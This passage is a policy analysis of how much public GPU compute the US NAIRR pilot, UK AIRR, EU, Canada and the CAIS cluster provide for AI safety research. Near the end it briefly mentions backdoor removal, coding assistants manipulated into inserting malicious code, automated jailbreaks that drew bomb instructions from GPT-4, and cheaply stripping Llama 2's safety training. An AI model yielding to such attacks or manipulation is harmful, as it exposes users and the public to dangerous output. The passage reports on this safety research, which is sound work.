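The best-known estimate of the pilot's size comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET added up the peak 16-bit speeds of the six sets of machines that government laboratories and university centres offered in April 2024, which had about 29,000 GPUs in total. It used "dense" figures where it could and got 3.77 exaFLOP/s (3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations per second), which it described as "roughly 5,000 H100 GPUs".

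Dividing 3.77 exaFLOP/s by 5,000 gives 754 teraFLOP/s per H100. CSET does not say which version of the H100 it meant, but 754 is very close to the rating of the slower one, which Nvidia sells as a plug-in card. The faster version, which large AI clusters use, reaches 989 teraFLOP/s, and at that speed the pilot's machines equalled about 3,800 H100s. The total falls to about 2,000 when measured in H100e, because most of the 29,000 GPUs were V100s, which have no fast 8-bit mode.

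All of these figures are installed capacity, and most of the machines also served climate science, physics and other fields. CSET therefore made a second estimate, of the computation that the pilot had allocated to AI projects by mid-2024. For each machine, it calculated:

FLOP allocated = peak FLOP/s of the whole machine × hours allocated × 3,600 ÷ number of GPUs (or nodes)

A node is one server, often with several GPUs. Some centres allocate computing time in GPU-hours and others in node-hours, so the divisor has to match the unit. Projects had received about 3.3 million GPU-hours and node-hours combined, and CSET's total was about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

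That is much less than the installed capacity suggests. At full speed, the six sets of machines would have done all the allocated work in under ten days. The whole allocation equals about 900,000 hours on one H100 of the faster kind, running at its peak. That is roughly 100 H100s running for a year, or 200 for the six months that the first projects had.

CSET lists several limitations that could make its estimate too high or too low. The largest is probably its assumption that every chip runs at full speed. At 40% utilisation, the projects would have completed about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. CSET also left out 750,000 of the 3.3 million hours because the pilot had not assigned them to particular machines. If those hours were like the rest, including them would raise the full-speed total to about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

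The mix of hardware is harder to correct for. Frontera, a supercomputer in Texas, had over 17,000 general-purpose processors and only 360 GPUs. The processors count towards the total, but hardly anyone trains AI models on them. CSET also ignored memory. Most of the V100s had 16 gigabytes each, a fifth of what an H100 has, so a model that fits on one H100 might have to be split across five or more V100s. Both problems make the pilot's machines look more useful for AI than they were.

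Demand seems to have been far higher than supply. OpenMined, a nonprofit that supplies privacy software to the pilot, reports in its review *One Year In* that researchers had requested 100 million GPU-hours, about thirty times the 3.3 million that CSET counted. The two figures may not cover the same period or the same machines. The average over 600 requests would be nearly 170,000 GPU-hours, so a few very large requests may account for much of the total.

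*Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) gives applicants an example request for 50,000 GPU-hours, plus 25,000 hours on another type of accelerator, to cover about 200 training runs. Using 50,000 GPU-hours in a year would keep about six GPUs running continuously.

### GPT-4 and the closure of Summit

CSET also calculated how long the pilot's machines would take to train some well-known models if they did nothing else:

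| Model | All pilot machines at full speed | Time the developer took |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 64 days | 95 days |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | 153 days | 100 days |
| Llama 2-70B (Meta) | about 2 days | 90 days |

These figures make it look as if the pilot could have trained GPT-4 faster than OpenAI did, because they compare the pilot's theoretical speed with the time a real training run took, including delays and idle chips. CSET also warns that the companies' hardware probably exceeded the pilot's. At 3.77 exaFLOP/s, the pilot would perform about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 64 days. OpenAI's cluster must have averaged 2.5 exaFLOP/s to do the same in 95 days. At 40% utilisation, the pilot's machines would average 1.5 exaFLOP/s and take 160 days. Even this figure depends on using computers in six different places as one cluster, which no project could do.

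By mid-2024, the pilot had allocated a total of about 15% of the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI had released ten months before the pilot began. CSET judged this enough to train GPT-3.5 or Anthropic's Claude 2 once, but the pilot was never going to give that much to one project.

Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee with more than 27,500 GPUs, supplied 87.5% of the 3.77 exaFLOP/s. Frontera supplied another 4.5%, and Delta, at the University of Illinois, about 4%. Summit was due to close in October 2024, nine months after the pilot started. The other machines together had 0.47 exaFLOP/s, equal to fewer than 500 of the faster version of the H100, and would have needed well over 500 days at full speed to train GPT-4.

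Few safety researchers could have used Summit. Applicants had to show that their project needed at least 20% of the machine, or about 5,500 GPUs, when most academic experiments need only a few. Of the first 35 projects, 27 went to NSF-funded machines, and most of those 27 received time on Delta, according to NCSA, which runs it. Summit's closure therefore probably interrupted only a few projects, although it removed most of the pilot's nominal capacity.

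### The public machines in 2026

Dahan and colleagues' January 2026 list no longer includes Summit but does include several machines with H100s, of which the pilot had few in April 2024. The table gives the main types of GPU on the list, converted at the usual rates.

| GPU | Machines | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, including GH200 | Vista (608), DeltaAI (456), Expanse AI (136), Bridges-2 (80), Anvil AI (80) | 1,360 | 1,360 |
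| A100 | Delta (400), Jetstream-2 (360), Anvil (64), Lonestar-6 (48), PATh (at least 32) | 904 | 285 |
| V100 | Bridges-2 (264), Expanse (208) | 472 | 30 |

The total is about 1,700 H100e. The table omits some older GPUs and experimental accelerators, but they would probably add less than a tenth. On the 16-bit measure that CSET used, the total is also about 1,700, less than half of the 3,800 available when Summit was running. The newer chips are much better suited to large language models, so researchers may well be better off than this fall suggests. OpenAI had about a thousand times this much compute at the end of 2025.

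The 1,700 H100e figure is again installed capacity. An older NSF programme, ACCESS, grants time on some of the same machines to researchers in every field, and many of the pilot's own projects are in medicine and agriculture. At 90% availability, DeltaAI's 456 H100s supply about 3.6 million GPU-hours a year. It is not clear from the list how many of those hours go to NAIRR projects.

DeltaAI, which like Delta is at the University of Illinois, supports the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project of particular interest to safety researchers. The project, based at Northeastern University, lets scientists examine and change what happens inside very large open-weight models while the models run. Such models need more memory than most university groups have. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes how the project uses DeltaAI to give outside researchers this access. Many groups can share one running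 copy of a model, so the same GPUs serve far more people than if each group loaded its own.

### What companies have donated

The easiest donation to measure on NSF's list of partners is a million H100-hours from Voltage Park, a cloud company. NSF's announcement is undated, but Voltage Park must have joined between April 2025, when Antypas did not count it among the partners, and September, when Michael and Middelkoop did. A million hours would keep 114 H100s running for a year and would cost $2.0 to $3.5 million at 2026 prices. The donation is slightly larger than all of the pilot's allocations by mid-2024, which were equivalent to 900,000 H100-hours. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could supply the same amount of compute in about 35 minutes.

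Nvidia's contribution is larger in dollars. The company valued it at $30 million, including $24 million for computing on DGX Cloud, its own rental service. At $2.00 to $3.50 an hour, $24 million buys 6.9 to 12 million H100-hours. This estimate is optimistic because Nvidia valued its own gift, possibly at list prices, and the service included software and technical help.

Donors can also stop contributing. Michael and Middelkoop (September 2025) and Dahan and colleagues (January 2026) both listed DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as "On Pause". DGX Cloud may have returned since. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a guide from a company that sells grant-writing software, says successful applicants get at least four Nvidia servers for a month or more. At eight GPUs per server, the minimum is about 23,000 GPU-hours, a generous amount for one academic project.

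Microsoft gave $20 million in credits for Azure, its cloud service. If researchers spent all the credits on GPUs at the same range of prices, they would get 5.7 to 10 million H100-hours, but they can also use the credits to query models. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains open-weight models, offered 100,000 GPU-hours for a single project to train a model for science. Cerebras, a chipmaker, offered access to systems with up to four exaFLOP/s. This stated speed is higher than the combined speed of all the machines in CSET's estimate, but NSF does not say at what precision Cerebras measured it or for how many hours researchers could use the systems.

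By the end of March 2025, 266 projects had received resources from government agencies and 172 from companies, with some receiving both. Company donations were therefore a substantial part of the programme, at least by number of projects supported.

### The Operations Center, Horizon and the Department of Energy

The pilot was set to expire in January 2026 (Government Executive, 2026), but NSF kept it going. On 1 September 2026 NSF announced a permanent NAIRR Operations Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Their staff will manage the website through which researchers apply, coordinate the suppliers and train users.

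The award covers operations and coordination but not research or the purchase of infrastructure such as chips, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of NSF's call for bids. At current rental prices, $35 million would pay for 230 to 400 H100s for the same five years. Good support may be worth that much to researchers who have never used a supercomputer, but the Operations Center will still depend on what agencies and companies choose to lend. Congress has also not given NAIRR its own legal basis, although MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that senators from both parties reintroduced a bill to do so in 2026.

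In August 2026 NSF announced $100 million for up to ten regional AI hubs, a second programme that follows the same approach. NSF will pay for coordination, training and teaching materials, while universities, state governments, companies and philanthropists will supply the computers, so the amount of compute added will depend on those partners.

Horizon is the main new machine NSF is funding. It is part of the Leadership-Class Computing Facility in Texas, which has about $457 million in total funding. Bates says Horizon will have 100 times the AI computing capability of Frontera. Frontera has about 0.17 exaFLOP/s by CSET's figures, so a hundredfold increase would be 17 exaFLOP/s, the equivalent of about 17,000 H100s.

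The true figure could be much lower, because NSF does not say which precision it used for the comparison. Granted mentions "thousands of GB200 GPUs", and 2,000 of these would equal 5,000 H100e. Either figure would be several times the current compute of the pilot's public machines, and the higher one would be about 1% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

Researchers may have to wait a little longer for Horizon. Bates expected it to start during 2026, while Antypas gave the financial year 2027, which began in October 2026. In September 2026, NSF still described it in the future tense. Horizon will serve every branch of science, so only part of its time will go to AI research. Granted describes a route for selected NAIRR teams to use it, but nothing suggests that NSF has reserved time on Horizon for safety research.

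The Department of Energy has larger machines than NSF, and researchers can apply for some of them directly. Its INCITE programme is a competition for time on the exascale supercomputers at Oak Ridge and Argonne national laboratories. An exascale machine can do at least 10¹⁸ operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic. When the department announced the first NAIRR projects in 2024, it invited AI researchers to enter the competition, where they compete with physicists, chemists and climate scientists.

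Through NAIRR itself, the department offers the AI Testbed at Argonne, which has specialised accelerators from Cerebras, SambaNova, Graphcore and Groq. These can be very fast, but most safety researchers write their code for Nvidia's GPUs and would have to adapt it. Some of the systems suit only certain jobs. CSET notes that Groq's is designed for running finished models, not for training them.

### How much goes to safety research

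NSF does not appear to publish how many NAIRR awards concern AI safety or how many computing hours those projects receive, so safety's share is unknown. The NAIRR website lists each project's title, abstract and resources, so outsiders could make a rough count, but the first call's definition of trustworthy AI could also cover work on privacy, bias or the reliability of medical models.

The projects that NSF has chosen to publicise give some idea of the variety. Antypas highlighted four in April 2025, and NSF's two-year review described five in 2026. One, on agricultural pests, appears in both, which leaves eight. Four of the eight have at least some connection with safety:

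- A group at the University of Washington studied how to remove backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.
- Researchers at the University of Utah tested whether language models remain accurate and robust after compression, which makes them cheaper to run.
- A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette showed that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code.
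- The National Deep Inference Fabric gives researchers access to the internal workings of large models.

The other four concern agricultural pests, wildfires, cancer treatment and untying knots. The share across the whole programme is probably much lower than half, because NSF picks its examples to interest the public and Congress. The first 35 projects included work on the safety and security of language models, but also on permafrost and aquatic science.

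Safety has also become less prominent in the programme's aims since 2024, when it was the theme of the first call. Applicants in January 2026 could choose from six focus areas. The closest to safety combines AI methods for scientific discovery with "interpretability, security and trust". The other five cover subjects such as automation, sensitive data, simulation and training students. A safety project can still qualify, but it no longer has an advantage over a project that uses AI to discover new materials.

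Only one donor on NSF's list reserved compute for safety. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits to query its models, for research on "AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts". The full $1 million would cover about sixty small projects the size of one of Michael and Middelkoop's sample applications, which is for $16,000 to use an OpenAI model for a year. The credits do not let researchers train a model or examine its internals. Anthropic was founded with a focus on safety, but it gave ten researchers access to Claude for work on climate change.

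NAIRR therefore earmarks almost no GPU compute for safety. Safety projects may win much more in open competition. If they had a tenth of the time on the GPUs in the January 2026 table, which seems generous given how many other users those machines have, they would have the equivalent of about 170 H100s. One per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute at the end of 2025 was more than fifty times that.

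## Public AI supercomputers in the UK, the EU and Canada

The closest British counterpart to NAIRR is the AI Research Resource (AIRR). Unlike NAIRR, it has its own supercomputers, and the government has promised a public AI safety body priority access to them. The 2023 spring budget gave the programme £100 million. The government raised this to £300 million that November, on the first day of the AI Safety Summit it hosted.

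UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the agency that handles applications to AIRR, announced in *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* that the Frontier AI Taskforce would get priority access. The Taskforce was a government team that evaluated the risks of the most advanced models. It became the AI Safety Institute later that week, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

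### Isambard-AI and Dawn

The money went to two machines. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, so it counts as 5,448 H100e. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel GPUs. Intel rates each of them at about 1,660 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is 0.84 H100e, so Dawn adds about 860. Together the two machines have about 6,300 H100e, nearly four times as much as NAIRR's public machines had in January 2026.

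Dawn is probably less useful than its rating implies. It reached 19.5 petaFLOP/s (thousand trillion operations per second), or 36% of its theoretical peak, in the 64-bit test recorded in TOP500's *Dawn*.

Isambard-AI's best-known speed figure is also generous. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024), the Bristol team's account of the machine, gives its 8-bit speed as over 21 exaFLOP/s. Its 5,448 chips would reach 10.8 exaFLOP/s at the H100's dense rating, so the published figure cannot be for dense computation.

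The 5,448 chips would supply 47.7 million GPU-hours a year if they ran without a break, or about 43 million at 90% availability. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues put the full cost at over £300 million for five to six years of service, including electricity and staff. That is at least £1.16 to £1.40 per available GPU-hour, or about $1.57 to $1.89 at $1.35 to the pound. A small buyer who rented the same chips in 2026 would pay more.

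Most of this capacity arrived late. UKRI expected the machine to be running in summer 2024, but by April the Bristol team expected to finish it at the end of the year. According to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*, the full system was ready in mid-2025 and took its first regular users in August. Until then, researchers had only a first phase of 168 chips, 3% of the total.

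Those 168 chips were lightly used at first. The University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* (2025) reports that almost 60 projects used around 100,000 GPU-hours between January and June 2025, when the chips could have supplied more than 600,000. The average project used about 1,700. The university mentions AI safety research among the uses, alongside chemistry, medical imaging and the arts, but does not say how many of the GPU-hours went to it.

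### How much time a project can get

AIRR grants computing time, not money, through several routes whose awards differ greatly in size. The last column of the table shows the largest award as a share of Isambard-AI's 43 million GPU-hours a year.

| Route | Open to | GPU-hours per project | Time limit | Largest award as share of a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | 0.02% |
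| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized businesses | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | 0.05% |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Research teams and companies | 50,000–150,000 | 6 months | 0.3% |
| AI for Science (closed December 2025) | Research teams and companies | 200,000–1,000,000 | 6 months | 2.3% |
| AI open access (closed July 2026) | Research teams and companies | 50,000–1,400,000 | 6 or 12 months | 3.3% |
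| Sovereign AI fund | Start-ups the fund supports | Up to 1,000,000 | Not published | 2.3% |

A full Gateway award can run between four and five GPUs continuously for three months, which would cost $20,000 to $35,000 at 2026 rental prices. The largest open access award can run 160 GPUs continuously for a year, which would cost $2.8 to $4.9 million at the same prices, and few grants to academic safety researchers are that large.

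Few awards of that size are available. The UK government's *AI open access call* had a budget of 8 million GPU-hours, just under a fifth of Isambard-AI's annual total and enough for only five projects at the maximum award size or 160 at the minimum. UKRI set the same budget for the earlier AI for Science call, spread over both machines.

Gateway is the easiest route. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes a light review by staff, with access about a month after the application. When too many good projects apply, staff choose partly at random and favour first-time users. A project that has used 90% of its hours can ask once for another 50%.

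The open access call was more demanding. Each applicant had to review up to five competing proposals, and academic projects had to be led by someone employed at lecturer level or above, which would exclude many postdoctoral researchers. The organisers then sorted the proposals into three tiers and again used partial randomisation.

By late October 2026 the open access call had closed, and Gateway appears to have been the only general route still open to university groups. Rapid Access was also open, but only to small and medium-sized businesses developing AI products. The same limit on business size applies to the UK government's *Cloud access call*, a newer offer of computing time on commercial clouds. A doctoral student fine-tuning a small model could do a lot with 10,000 GPU-hours, but a group training many models from scratch would have to wait for the next large call.

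### Where safety research qualifies

Safety was prominent in AIRR's original plans. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues described safety and trustworthiness as a priority for the programme because the government had announced Isambard-AI in the run-up to the Safety Summit. In April 2024, Williams and Alam presented the government's draft access principles in *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity*. The principles listed "AI safety and understanding" as one of three kinds of research the machine should support, along with applied foundation models and large-scale AI.

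The later calls for large projects do not list AI safety. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), which offered the first computing time on the full machine, had four priority areas: fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials discovery, and defence and national security. A study of how language models represent facts could have applied under fundamental AI research, and a study of AI-assisted cyberattacks under defence and national security. Applicants had only a week to apply, from 30 June to 7 July 2025.

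The open access call was narrower still. Its priorities were AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology, and assessors scored each proposal partly on how well it matched them. A team developing ways to check an AI system's scientific reasoning might fit under scientific discovery, which included new algorithms and software tools, but a team studying whether chatbots deceive their users would struggle to explain why its work belonged there. The assessors were other applicants, so many were probably scientists who use AI as a tool and have no particular interest in its risks.

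Gateway is the route best suited to safety research, but it offers the smallest awards. Its list of possible topics includes algorithms that resist adversarial attacks or explain their decisions, and methods to detect and reduce bias. Applicants must say how their project supports the government's industrial strategy, its missions or another policy priority, and AI security is presumably one of those priorities.

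AIRR does reserve time for other groups. UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource* sets aside up to 6 million GPU-hours over three years for one cohort of fellows, or 500,000 each. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* names seven start-ups that have access through the fund and work on projects including AI coding assistants, drug research and microbe design. If all seven received the maximum, they would use about a sixth of Isambard-AI's capacity for a year. None of the calls reserves a comparable amount for safety researchers. The AI Security Institute seems to be the only safety body with its own claim on the machine.

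### What the AI Security Institute can use

The AI Security Institute says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of compute in AIRR and the government's exascale supercomputing programme. That figure is the value of national programmes that serve every field, so it is a poor guide to how much computing time the institute gets.

Much of the £1.5 billion is also for computers that researchers cannot yet use. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* puts total investment in the Bristol and Cambridge machines at about £350 million by 2030, less than a quarter of the £1.5 billion. The exascale programme was for a machine in Edinburgh, which the government shelved in August 2024 and revived in June 2025.

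There is better evidence that the institute has a share of Isambard-AI. Williams and Alam's slides list the sources of time on the machine as the government's allocation schemes, the AI Safety Institute, and shares for the university and the site's owner. The institute therefore had a separate place in the plans and did not have to compete for time through UKRI's calls. The slides do not give the size of its share.

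Under the terms of the open access call, the government can pause any project to make room for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements", and promises only to give as much notice as possible. The terms don't mention the institute, but an urgent test of a dangerous new model would be an obvious reason to give it priority this way.

The institute could also rent chips commercially. Its budget is £66 million a year, or about $89 million. Spending all of it at 2026 prices would rent 2,900 to 5,100 H100s around the clock, fewer chips than Isambard-AI has. The number it could actually rent must be much lower, because the institute also pays more than a hundred technical staff and funds outside research.

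*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a paper from the nonprofit Geodesic Research, is the clearest case of safety research on Isambard-AI. Its acknowledgement says the work was possible only because the AI Security Institute granted access to the machine, but does not give the number of GPU-hours. This shows that the institute passes some of its time on to outsiders, in addition to the cloud credits it offers through its Alignment Project. Geodesic also used credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate data and grade answers.

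*Deep Ignorance* (2025), an earlier paper by researchers at EleutherAI and the institute, tested whether removing dangerous material from a model's training data makes the model safer to release openly. The researchers thank the operators of "the Isambard compute cluster" for enabling the tampering experiments, which tested whether this protection could be undone. It is unclear which Isambard machine they used. They name the Met Office, Britain's weather service, as one of the operators, but it hosted Isambard-AI's two predecessors and not Isambard-AI. Those earlier machines used mainly general-purpose processors, so the experiments more likely ran on Isambard-AI, and the acknowledgement may be out of date. The GPUs for developing the filters came from CoreWeave, a private cloud company.

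Other evidence is weaker. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026), a paper on the inner workings of language models, cites McIntosh-Smith and colleagues' description of Isambard-AI. This suggests that its authors used the machine, since a paper on that subject would have little other reason to cite a supercomputer's design, but it does not prove that they did. The University of Bristol also mentions a project on how to train secure AI agents and how easily they can be corrupted.

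Safety researchers clearly use Isambard-AI, but it is unclear whether they use 1% of it or 20%. At 90% availability, 1% would be 430,000 GPU-hours a year and 20% would be 8.6 million. Even the whole machine has less than 1% of the compute OpenAI used for R&D at the end of 2025.

### Zenith and the twentyfold expansion

In January 2025 the government promised to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030, and it has committed an extra £1 billion to do so. The first addition is Zenith, a machine at Cambridge that opened to early users in August 2026. UKRI replaced Dawn with Zenith on the Gateway route on 15 October 2026. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* now lists only Isambard-AI and Zenith.

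The number of GPUs in Zenith can be worked out from a benchmark, although Cambridge does not prominently advertise it. In June 2026, TOP500 ranked a new Cambridge system with the same chips as Zenith 68th in the world and listed it with 156,672 cores, the small processing units inside its chips. Each Zenith server has 128 ordinary processor cores and eight AMD MI355X GPUs, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*. Each GPU counts as 256 cores, so each server has 2,176 cores in total. The system in the benchmark therefore had 72 servers and 576 GPUs.

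AMD rates the MI355X at about 5,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, or 2.5 H100e, so 576 of them equal about 1,460 H100e, 1.7 times as much as Dawn. But in January 2026 ITPro's *Dawn, one of the UK’s most powerful supercomputers* reported that £36 million would pay for a sixfold increase. The government may have compared the machines at a different precision, or Zenith may have more GPUs than the benchmark used.

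Progress towards the twentyfold expansion depends on the starting point. In January 2025 AIRR had Dawn and the first 168 chips of Isambard-AI, about 1,030 H100e. Measured from there, the target is about 21,000 H100e, and AIRR already has 6,900 with Isambard-AI and Zenith. If the starting point includes all of Isambard-AI, the target is about 126,000 H100e, and replacing Dawn with Zenith has raised the total by only a tenth.

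Zenith cost about £25,000 per H100e, if the £36 million covered the whole machine. At that price, £1 billion would buy about 40,000 H100e, which is enough for the lower target but only a third of the higher one. Meeting the higher target on that budget would require the price per H100e to fall by about two-thirds, which is possible because chips give more computing power per pound each year.

Zenith will help some safety experiments more than its size suggests, because each of its GPUs has 288 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 gigabytes in 16-bit form, so it would fit on one Zenith server but would need at least six of Isambard-AI's, which have 384 gigabytes of GPU memory each. Gateway offers 10,000 hours on either machine, but an hour on Zenith supplies about 2.5 times as much computing power. Researchers who use PyTorch, the standard software for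 this work, can generally run code written for Nvidia's chips on Zenith without changing it.

The University of Cambridge's *Zenith*, which describes the launch of the Zenith supercomputer, concentrates on cancer, climate and clean energy. Cambridge has not presented the machine as one for safety research. A second public programme, the National Compute Resource, helped pay for it, so AIRR projects may not get all of its time. The government built another new British machine, the £45 million Sunrise, for fusion energy (Computer Weekly, *UK Atomic Energy Authority readies fusion simulation AI supercomputer*), so it is of no use to safety researchers.

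### The EU and Canada

The European Union's largest public machine is JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany. It has about 24,000 GH200 chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI. It ranked fourth in the June 2025 Top500, behind three American government machines (Tom's Hardware, *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500*). Researchers apply for time through European and German calls that cover all of science. The EU has also chosen 19 AI Factories, centres that combine a supercomputer with technical support and give start-ups and small businesses free computing time. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five much larger "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. None of these programmes is known to reserve compute for safety research, so a European safety group has to compete with every other field,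 as it would in the United States.

Canada announced a C$2 billion sovereign compute strategy in December 2024. Up to C$1 billion is for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million is for private data centres, and up to C$300 million is for helping smaller companies buy computing time. Academics use national clusters, which gained roughly 1,500 H100s in 2025. They can run small jobs at low priority without entering a competition, but must apply each year for larger shares. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024, has C$50 million for its first five years. If it spent all of that on H100s at 2026 prices, it could keep about 230 to 410 of them running for the whole period. It has no publicly known share of the national clusters.

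## The Center for AI Safety's GPU cluster

The clearest example of compute reserved for AI safety research is the GPU cluster of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and depends partly on donations. CAIS opened the cluster in February 2023, and safety researchers could use it for free. *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation* describes 256 A100s in 32 servers, hosted on Oracle's cloud.

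The cluster's 256 A100s are equivalent to about 81 H100s. Running continuously, they would supply 2.2 million A100-hours a year, or about 2 million at 90% availability. Renting 81 H100s for a year would cost $1.4 million to $2.5 million at 2026 prices.

In January 2026, NAIRR's public machines had about twenty times as much computing power as the CAIS cluster, but they serve every field that uses AI. Safety projects would need almost 5% of the time on those machines to get as much compute as the cluster could give them.

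The H100e figure understates how useful the cluster was for experiments limited by memory, because each of its A100s has as much memory as an H100. A model with 70 billion parameters fits on two GPUs of either type. It runs more slowly on the A100s, but that may not matter to a researcher studying its inner workings.

The Center for AI Safety approves each project in advance and can suspend anyone who uses the cluster for something else. It excludes work that improves a model's general capabilities, such as its reasoning or its accuracy on typical tasks, and work that makes a model safer only by making it more capable. A project to reduce a chatbot's factual errors by training it to reason better would probably not qualify. NAIRR's first call, by contrast, welcomed work on accuracy and reliability.

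CAIS's own research helps to explain this rule. Its 2024 review of the year, *AISN #45*, summarises a paper arguing that scores on most tests of language models, including many safety tests, closely follow general capability and training compute. If so, a project that raises a model's safety scores may only have made the model more capable, and developers already pay for that work.

The Center for AI Safety still defines safety research fairly broadly. The projects it lists as supported include work on detecting Android malware and finding software vulnerabilities, which another funder might have classed as cybersecurity.

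### How researchers share the GPUs

Approved projects have no set limit on GPUs or GPU-hours, but in practice the queue limits how much they can use. Researchers submit jobs to SLURM, a program many computing centres use to schedule jobs. SLURM ranks jobs by size, waiting time, and how much each group has already used the cluster compared with other groups. Jobs that need many GPUs get lower priority, and a group that asks for more GPUs than it needs will wait longer next time.

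Jobs can run for at most 48 hours unless CAIS staff agree to an exception. A job that uses one eight-GPU server for the full 48 hours gets 384 A100-hours, or about 120 H100-hours. Researchers can split a longer training run into several jobs if their program saves its progress, but each job has to go through the queue.

These rules suit a cluster with many users. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023) reports that about 200 people were working on 63 projects by November 2023. An equal split would have given each project four GPUs, or about 36,000 A100-hours a year. That equals about 11,000 H100-hours, slightly more than one full Gateway award on Isambard-AI. The real shares must have varied widely, since some projects were probably idle while others ran large experiments.

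Demand also rose in the few weeks before conference deadlines, because machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. CAIS warns that reserving GPUs in advance may be impossible at those times. It reviews projects three times a year, soon after the deadlines of the three main conferences. Applicants can request four or eight months of access, which lasts until the next review or the one after it, and can then apply for more time.

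A project leader can add up to four collaborators, or more if CAIS agrees. CAIS also lets people in training programmes and others early in their careers use certain parts of the cluster only. This was useful for researchers without a university post, who could not have led an academic project under AIRR's open access call.

### What the cluster produced

CAIS reports that by the end of 2024 the cluster had supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers, 77 of them from that year, and that the papers had more than 4,000 citations. Its web page about the cluster has given lower figures of about 100 papers and 150 users. The 150 may be the number of people active at one time. It can't be a running total, because CAIS had already counted about 200 users by November 2023.

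One of the best-known papers, by Zou, Wang and colleagues, showed that a program could find ways around the safety training of GPT-4 and other models, which then gave harmful answers such as instructions for building a bomb. The New York Times covered the paper, and CAIS credits it with starting research on automatic attacks against language models.

A second paper, *The Reversal Curse*, found that a language model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not automatically learn that B is A. This is basic research on how models generalise, and its connection with safety is less direct.

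In a third project, researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. For a few hundred dollars, they trained the model further until it refused less than 1% of harmful requests. This matters for the debate over open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can do the same. It also shows how little compute an influential safety paper may need, since $300 would rent about 100 hours on an H100 at 2026 prices.

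The number of papers is therefore a poor measure of how much compute safety research needs. If the cluster had 256 GPUs running continuously from its launch to the end of 2024, it supplied about 4.3 million A100-hours. That is an average of at most 39,000 A100-hours per paper, which would cost $25,000 to $43,000 at 2026 prices for the same computing power. Some papers needed a tiny fraction of this, and some of the GPU time went to failed or unpublished experiments.

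It is also hard to know which papers would have existed without the cluster. In CAIS's 2023 user survey, 70% of the research groups that replied said their project would have been impossible in its current scope without the cluster, and the other 30% said it had significantly sped up their work. CAIS does not say how many groups replied, and people who rely on free GPUs have a good reason to praise them. Some of the projects described as impossible "in its current scope" might also have been possible on a smaller scale. Still, many academics plausibly could not have paid for the larger experiments themselves.

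Some of the papers came from CAIS itself. In its 2023 review, CAIS describes the work on automatic attacks as its own research, along with at least two other projects on the cluster's list of supported papers. One tested whether AI agents behave ethically, and the other assessed the trustworthiness of GPT models. CAIS does not publish how it divides the GPUs between its own staff and outside researchers, so the 81 H100e is an upper limit on what the cluster gave outsiders.

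### From 256 GPUs to 80

Access became harder for new applicants to get in 2025. In September the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) still listed 256 GPUs on its page, but said it was accepting new outside applications only from researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Its application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, was closed altogether in November. The form mentioned "current limited capacity" and said that applications were primarily for professors.

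By May 2026, the page about the cluster listed only 80 GPUs, and CAIS was taking no new outside applications. Eighty A100s are equivalent to about 25 H100s and supply at most 700,000 GPU-hours a year. The cluster had lost 69% of its capacity, while OpenAI's fleet had grown several-fold since the end of 2024.

The date of the cut is uncertain. The technical documentation still described 256 GPUs in December 2025, which would place the cut in the following five months, but CAIS may not have kept that document up to date. It is also uncertain whether the cluster still had 80 GPUs later in 2026. A newer CAIS guide, *Getting Started*, was online in July but does not give the number of GPUs. One of its examples shows an A100, but that example dates from February 2025.

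The cluster was still open in November 2026, when *CAIS Field Building* listed it among the Center for AI Safety's active projects and described access as free. According to the July guide, new users should have the leader of their research group contact an administrator, so groups that already have access can probably still add members. It is unclear how many outside groups remain.

CAIS does not appear to have explained the reduction. In June 2026, its website linked to impact reports for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025. The latest detailed figures for users and papers therefore come from before the cut and do not reflect the output of an 80-GPU cluster.

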